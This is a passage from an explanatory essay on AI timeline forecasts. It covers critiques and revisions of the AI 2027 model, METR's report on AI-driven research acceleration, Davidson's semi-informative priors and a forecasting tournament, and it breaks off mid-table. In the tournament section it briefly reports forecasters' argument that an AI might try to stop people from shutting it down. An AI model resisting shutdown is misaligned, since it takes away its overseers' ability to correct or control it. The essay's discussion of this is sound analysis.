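titotal next ran the model backwards. The code had AI speeding up research by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025, but for 2022 the same equation gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI had then been holding researchers back. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

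The written method also differed from the code. The written account fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and showed AI reaching 1.5 in 2026. Instead of using that curve, the simulation drew the date AI would reach 1.5 from ranges that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he said the fit had informed the choice. titotal at first wrote that the account had left out the ranges, then found them in a table and apologised. The fit also required a guess at the highest score AI could reach. The forecasters guessed about 2.0, but a guess of 1.4 would have kept the curve from ever reaching 1.5.

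A widely shared graph of the AI 2027 forecast turned out not to come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of the model's 10%, and it left out METR's two earliest models, which fitted the curve badly. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's authors, had compared new AI results with this graph and presented the match as mild support for the forecast.

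### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* followed in late 2025. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for the problems they had found.

The result for 2022 had exposed a bug. Lifland had meant the model to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, so that halfway between factors of 1.1 and 8.5 the speed-up would be 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The code interpolated the whole factor instead and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Research therefore accelerated too early in every simulation, and fixing this alone moved the median nine months later.

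Lifland had made a larger correction in May 2025, before titotal published. It made each further gain require more research effort, as in Davidson's model, and moved the trend method's median 13 months later. Smaller changes in the same update brought the total shift to 18 months. Together with the bug fix, the update moved Lifland's median for that method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

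The authors kept their main conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility. A 30% chance supports that conclusion, but it is a different forecast from one that puts the chance above 50%.

Anyone who read the code in April 2025 could have found the bug, the unused fit and the mislabelled graph. The authors found another error in the graph well after titotal had written about it. They admitted that they would have caught the bug if they had run the model backwards, which takes an afternoon and needs no new evidence. How to treat diminishing returns was more a matter of judgment, but Davidson had already published a way to model them.

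### What the data of 2025 could not settle

A separate dispute concerned the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points in METR's trend, and both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, to show how much the date on which AI reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold depends on the assumptions chosen.

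| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings, with faster research | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 rate continues unchanged | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate continues | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never |

The AI 2027 forecasters said they liked this part of the critique, but concluded that they should have given shrinking doubling times a probability above 45%. Their main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If developers ever build one with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

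That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. The authors acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. To choose a shape for the growth curve, Lifland estimated how much easier each doubling gets, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He estimated a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. He called this weak evidence, though little other evidence was available.

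They also answered the example of the 15-nanosecond start. If doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with much slower doublings, so a user who lowers the horizon should also lengthen T. This makes the curve coherent, but the user then has to supply the relationship between capability and doubling speed that was in dispute.

titotal and the authors also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data before people made decisions from a forecast, and had seen people base life decisions on this one. The authors replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school relies on some view of when AGI will come, even if they never state it, and a flawed model combined with intuition should do better than intuition alone. Publishing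 the model also let other people correct it, as titotal had just done.

This is a good argument for building the model and showing the code, but a weaker defence of how the forecast looked to readers who saw only the graphs. The authors seem to have partly accepted that, because in December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. Both sides recommended plans that would work under great uncertainty, but they disagreed about whether numbers help in making such plans.

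### Doubts from outside the model

Some critics asked how this kind of forecast usually goes wrong, rather than disputing its equations. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, argued that listing the gaps between a benchmark and a real job has worked poorly in the past, because people discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. A reply defending the forecast said that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of the real job, but accepted chess as a cautionary example, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master it.

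The forecasters had guessed how much to allow for overlooked gaps, and FutureSearch's guess was almost three times Lifland's. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which explains FutureSearch's later dates, added that it is hard to consider every factor when working inside a model. Because of this difficulty, Lifland moved his overall median to 2030, later than either method gave, and FutureSearch moved its own from 2032 to 2033.

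Another objection is that the work AI doesn't take over could limit the speedup. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the extreme case, in which this limit is strict. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, even instant coding can only double their output. To reach Lifland's factor of 8.5 through faster coding alone, coding would have to take up 88% of the work. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher, which would relax this limit, although their definition didn't require it. The argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy is weaker here, because the forecast is about AI companies using their own systems.

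### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December. It predicted when an automated coder would arrive, a slightly weaker milestone than the old model's, at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

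The press treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The authors' own medians had never been 2027, so they had moved less than the article suggested.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
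|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Within months, the forecast dates began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave faster doublings of the time horizon as one reason. They had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, but after METR revised its tasks and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Productivity, a news site, reported Lifland's change of date.

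By August, the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knew what horizon AI would need to fully automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people still disagreed about the shape of the curve. The update added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

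For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The horizon and revenue methods gave much the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

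### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The new method had the advantage of using uplift, which measured what the forecast was about, but its uplift figures came mostly from employees' impressions. METR published better evidence on November 5, 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

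METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive August version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

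They now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than automated coding, and in August Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of their model that matched the new speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The predicted dates were later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

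Other readers of the report were more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic said the report was missing too much, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more and better concrete evidence. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic had removed the analysis of them, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report that bears most directly on Kwa's argument.

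### The scenario's predictions so far

AI 2027 also made many smaller predictions for earlier dates. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared those for mid-2025 with what happened and found that nearly all had come true by the end of September, about a month late. It added that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

When the AI Futures Project first graded its own scenario, it estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Benchmark scores and data centres raised that average considerably. The speed-up of research, which drives the story, had reached only 17% of what the project predicted. In August 2026 the project raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. It judged the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI transforms programming, to be very accurate. It considered the account of mid-2026 less accurate because, as far as it could tell, China had not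 merged its AI projects into one national effort, and public concern about AI had not risen in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

Three months later, METR's estimate implied that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months after that. This put reality ahead of the scenario on a measure where it had lagged far behind. Part of the change may reflect better measurement, since the earlier figures were the authors' own rough estimates.

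### Which assumptions have held up

The 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed has so far been more accurate than METR's long-run rate of seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at about four hours. That is four doublings from 15 minutes in little more than a year, which is faster than Lifland and Jurkovic assumed. The comparison is rough because it relies on one strong model and a revised set of tasks, but the seven-month rate would have given a horizon of less than an hour.

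The shape of the curve is still in doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. For METR's time horizons and two other measures, two straight lines on a logarithmic scale did best, with the second steeper than the first. The steeper line seems to have begun with reasoning models. This looks more like titotal's suggestion of a new constant rate than like doubling times that keep shrinking. The further acceleration at Anthropic complicates that, but METR attributes it mostly to AI's help with research, which the 2025 model treated separately from the shape of the curve.

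The two earliest dates in titotal's table are almost certainly wrong. Naam cites an estimate that the longest tasks the best models can complete take 30 to 40 hours, far short of ten years.

Naam's main complaint is that time horizons on METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. Data from inside two AI companies suggest that the real tasks AI can complete with 80% success are those that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Lifland had expected a large gap, so he required a horizon of ten years on METR's scale instead of six months of real work, which allowed for a factor of 20. If the true factor is 41, the horizon would have to double about one more time, which would add a few months to his forecast.

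The gap would matter much more if it were still growing, as Naam believes it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and typical work at AI companies, and no sign of rapid growth. It also estimated that on programming tasks whose results are easy to check, horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's. A single time horizon therefore reflects the choice of tasks as much as the AI's ability.

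The bug made the assumption about early help with research too strong in the first model, and in December 2025 the authors weakened the assumption further on their own judgment. Eleven months later, METR's report suggested that they had gone too far. The bug was still a mistake, since it gave impossible results for the past, but removing it didn't bring this part of the forecast closer to what METR later measured. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the December model was less wrong than it now appears.

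Lifland's allowance for unknown problems has followed a similar course. In 2025 he made this allowance by moving his median from the model's December 2028 to 2030, and in August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected a more advanced system in 2027. These later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but several leading companies had by then supported a voluntary slowdown. If they carry it out, a late arrival will not show that the model was wrong.

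## Semi-informative priors, a forecast made without a model of AI

Bio Anchors and its successors each describe how people might build AI, and critics can look for mistakes in that description. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to make a forecast without such a description. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers are putting in and that they have not yet built AGI, but nothing about how their systems work or what they can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by 2036.

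A prior is a probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because he based it on general knowledge of how research projects go and left out the state of AI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

### Deriving the rule

The method begins with a problem posed by the mathematician Laplace. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, what is the chance that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before any sunrises are observed, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that the sun will rise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2).

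For AGI, each year of research is a trial with an unknown chance p of success, and every trial so far has failed. Laplace's assumption would make the chance of success in the first year 1/2. Davidson let the forecaster choose a lower figure, 1/a. This corresponds to giving each value of p a starting weight proportional to (1 − p)^(a−2), which makes the average value of p equal to 1/a. A year of failure has probability 1 − p, so each failed year multiplies the weights by 1 − p. After n failed years they are proportional to (1 − p)^(a+n−2), which is the starting formula with a + n in place of a. Therefore

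chance of success in the next year = 1/(a + n)

The chance of failure in that year is (a + n − 1)/(a + n). To find the chance of continued failure from year n to year m, multiply the yearly chances together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of continued failure = (a + n − 1)/(a + m − 1)

Counting from 1956, researchers had failed for 64 years by 2020 and will have tried for 80 by 2036. The chance of success between those dates is 1 − (a + 63)/(a + 79), or 16/(a + 79).

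| Chance in the first year | Value of a | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5% |

However easy someone thought AGI was in 1956, the formula never gives more than a 16/80, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. Decades of failure rule out great confidence that AGI is near, but they do much less to justify great confidence that it is far off. A forecaster who started with a 1/300 chance for the first year would have given 5.1% to the first 16 years of research, and after 64 years of failure would still give 4.2% to the next 16. In this framework, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take many centuries.

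The forecaster can also choose how much weight to give each failed year. Davidson usually counted each one once, but thought it reasonable to count it twice. Doing so lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should perhaps count for more than a year in which a few dozen do, so in a second version Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work ever spent on AI research. He set the chance per trial so that the answer would stay the same for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years become 160, the 80 become 200, and the chance of success is 1 − 459/499, or 8%. The chance rises by less than a factor of two and a half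 because faster growth also means more past failures.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert between research and computation, Davidson used the study of image classifiers that Cotra had relied on. Over seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled, better algorithms halved the computation required about five and a half times. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 ordinary years.

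The computation used in the largest run had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude since 1956, which counts as about 190 ordinary years of failure. Davidson expected it to grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, or by 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. These assumptions gave probabilities of about 7% and 12%. He raised his central figure for this version to 15% by averaging in variants based on the computation done by a human brain and by evolution, though he admitted that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise.

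| Trials counted by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each version a starting weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then moved weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious choices gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while bolder ones gave 18% and 35%.

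### Where the first-year chance comes from

The result depends most on *a*. There is no record of past AGI projects to estimate it from, so Davidson used four reference classes instead.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 |
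| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten candidates, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about one in 170 open ones a year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but his examples were all successes, which makes such projects look easier than they are. His figure of 1/300 for this class, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century, tries to correct for that. The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant to building AGI. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. Without using a formula, he settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

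Davidson's reviewers proposed other reference classes. One consisted of ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Another was based on the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not calculate the probabilities these would give. He had picked his own four classes because he could get a usable number from them, not because they were the most relevant.

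Laplace's seemingly neutral equal weights amount to a strong opinion. They imply that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Davidson concluded that forecasters should distrust priors whose main attraction is simplicity or symmetry.

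The forecast also depends on the chosen starting date. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 2000, when a computer as powerful as the brain first became affordable to a very large project, gives a 4.8% chance by 2036. Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols, gives 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age as much as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the 0.2% figure rose to about 3%.

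### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what AI resembles

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about reference classes since at least 2005. In their mailing-list exchange *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) denied that any outside view of AI's arrival existed. He thought the method needed past cases so alike that they were nearly repeated draws from one source. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tended to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such requirement.

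Yudkowsky's later essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives an example of how much the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. A blogger called taw had put belief in a technological singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of those had ever come true. Hanson instead compared a singularity to the rare moments when growth switched to a much faster mode, of which he counted perhaps four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

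Hanson warned that people who prefer the inside view usually explain why their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom, and he advised meeting such excuses with "a wary open mind". A commenter on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* was suspicious of those who use the outside view, writing that in cases like these, people search selectively for a reference class that supports them.

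Yudkowsky's requirement that cases be nearly identical would rule out too much. His own later argument against Bio Anchors relied partly on a handful of failed forecasts that were no more alike than Hanson's transitions. His objection that reference classes are chosen selectively is harder to answer. Davidson's best protection against it was to use several classes that gave different results and to publish each result. A reader who thinks AGI is more like alchemy than aviation can at least see how much that opinion changes the forecast.

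### What the method can find

A forecast of this kind can't reveal a false assumption about AI, because it makes hardly any. It also barely depends on whether researchers are getting closer to AGI. With a = 300, the chance of AGI in the coming year was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 at the end of 2026. Between those dates, AI systems learned to do programming tasks that take people hours, but the only change in the calculation was the addition of six more years without AGI.

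Davidson left such evidence out on purpose so that readers could add it themselves. Even a small addition can change the forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's starting chance, which gives 20% by 2036, but also knows that AGI needs three independent breakthroughs, all sought without success since 1956. Each breakthrough then has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of getting all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson did test models in which AGI needs many steps, and their results were within about a factor of two of his simple model's, but only because he assumed nothing about how many steps remained.

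He also uses that result to answer the complaint that the chance of success cannot have been the same every year. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on LessWrong went further and called the method useless, arguing that the idea of a "first trial" has no clear meaning. The objection is fair if the first-year chance is meant to describe what could have happened in 1956, but weaker if it summarises how long a forecaster expects such projects to take. People can debate a value of 1/300 on those terms, because it means even odds of success within 299 years.

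Faster algorithmic progress moved Bio Anchors' date earlier, but it lowers the chance of AGI in Davidson's third version, because the formula uses the speed of that progress only to convert between research and computation. If a doubling of research is worth ten doublings of computation instead of five, each increase in computation counts for less, and the results fall from about 7% and 12% to 4% and 8%.

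The method's assumptions can still be checked against later events. Training computation grew by a little over three orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in 2025, almost as much as Davidson's lower projection allowed by 2036. But correcting the projection has little effect on the forecast. Even if computation keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, the third version gives about a 10% chance of AGI from 2026 to 2036, because the extra growth before 2026 counts as extra failure to develop it.

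Finding the assumptions in Davidson's report takes some work. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. In Davidson's report, a list of inputs in an appendix shows that 25% of the starting weight in the central estimate went to the variants based on brains and evolution. The estimate was meant to ignore how AI works, but some of its optimism came from the same figures that Bio Anchors uses. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identifies the framework's most important parts as the reference classes and the upward adjustments from the other definitions of a trial.

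### Inside-view and outside-view dates compared

Epoch AI later compared Davidson's forecast with four other models, using estimates available in 2022. One of the outside-view models extended Hanson's work by using the number of times the economy had doubled between his transitions. Another started from a guess at the fraction of necessary insights researchers already had, and assumed that new ones would arrive at a steady rate.

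| Model | Type | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Inside view | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside view | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Growth transitions | Outside view | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Count of insights | Outside view | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

The models don't all forecast the same event. The second, for example, forecasts when a human brain will be simulated in detail, and AI may not need such a simulation. But the gap between inside-view and outside-view models is too wide for these differences in definition to explain. Epoch AI attributed it mainly to the large share of probability that outside-view models assign to dates centuries away. That share probably corresponds to futures where AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, whereas inside-view models extend trends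 that people already understand.

Forecasters who used their own judgment mostly gave even earlier dates. The median was 2039 on Metaculus and 2043 for Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record. Samotsvety's dates had recently become much earlier, in large part because its members had moved from outside-view models towards inside-view ones.

Inside-view and outside-view forecasts have since moved further apart. Many inside-view estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The simple calendar rule with a = 300 now gives 2.6%. Each further year without AGI lowers that figure, however much AI improves, so the widening gap is not evidence that the inside-view dates are too early. Under Davidson's prior, the probability of AGI by 2050 was about one in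 nine.

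## Superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Davidson's method left out nearly everything about AI except how long and how hard people had worked on it. Another way to take an outside view is to rely on people whose past forecasts were accurate, whatever method they use. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on near-term questions, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who were accurate about the next few years tended to share a particular view of the distant future.

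### How superforecasters earned the name

The name "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Each year the project put its most accurate forecasters into elite teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if luck had explained them. This held two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, teams of the top 2% also did better than would be expected from their members' individual records, and they wrote more and longer comments on each other's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of today's superforecasters qualified through the original project, and the rest through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

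They earned this record mostly on questions about politics and economics that had answers within about two years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, notes little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Knowledge of the subject can matter more over long periods. In *Long range subjective probability* (2016), specialists forecasting up to 25 years ahead beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

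### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes too slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for distant ones. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and they were scored on how accurately they predicted the others' forecasts. The institute also offered prizes for persuasive written reasons. Over four stages, participants refined their individual forecasts by working in teams, and each team wrote a summary of its arguments.

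Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who are good at predicting what careful forecasters will conclude are also good at judging the truth. Hadshar reports some evidence for this over short periods and none yet over long ones. People with high scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's thinking more than insight into the risks.

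### What the two groups predicted

These are the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the experts who specialised in AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
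| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour conversation test against people trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. About 30 AI experts answered the questions about risk, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the questions about Bostrom, so one person could noticeably shift those medians.

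As Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the answers also depended heavily on the wording. Superforecasters surveyed by the institute after the tournament put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, lower than the chance they had given to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. These forecasts are inconsistent, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The AI experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The institute did not pay for accuracy in this survey, which may have made people less careful.

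The answer format can also distort estimates of very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in two formats, and their estimates were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. One of the institute's employees, commenting on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test them for it.

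### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Some of the questions matched inputs to Bio Anchors, so the superforecasters can be compared with Cotra one parameter at a time. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of the computation required. This moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

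| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Spending made the most difference. Many superforecasters multiplied the current cost of a large training run by a modest amount. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive run so far had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024. They had made that forecast about two years after Cotra's report, and for an earlier date.

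On algorithmic progress, where Cotra made her largest error, the tournament's forecasters came closer to what researchers later measured. This was partly because the question covered only image recognition, so they had no reason to adjust for a harder goal as Cotra had. Their forecast halving time of 1.6 years was still more than twice what later estimates imply. Starting from the present and allowing for modest change worked badly for a quantity growing several-fold a year.

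### The reasons they gave

Superforecasters relied more on base rates and the poor record of earlier predictions, while experts relied more on features specific to AI. The teams' summaries don't attribute arguments to either group, but the arguments follow this division fairly closely.

People who expected AI to arrive late or do little harm pointed out that Kurzweil and others had been wrong before and that forecasts on Metaculus had been too optimistic about AI. They expected obstacles that nobody had foreseen, and thought the last part of the work might be by far the hardest. On extinction, they argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult in practice, since millions of people live in remote places and others would defend themselves. Those who gave higher probabilities replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted. They thought an AI might improve itself or try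 to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

The appeal to Kurzweil's forecast was premature because its date, 2029, had not arrived. The argument about unforeseen obstacles is open to Cotra's objection to general doubts, that unforeseen discoveries could just as well make AI arrive sooner. The argument that killing everyone would be difficult in practice is different because it concerns a specific step in the path to extinction and would apply even if AI came early.

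### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' forecast dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts grew by 35%.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave ordinary explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had never seen the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months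 of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The "AI experts" in the tables are the specialists who volunteered for this tournament and stayed in it.

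### The results up to 2025

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The clearest result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
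|---|---|---|
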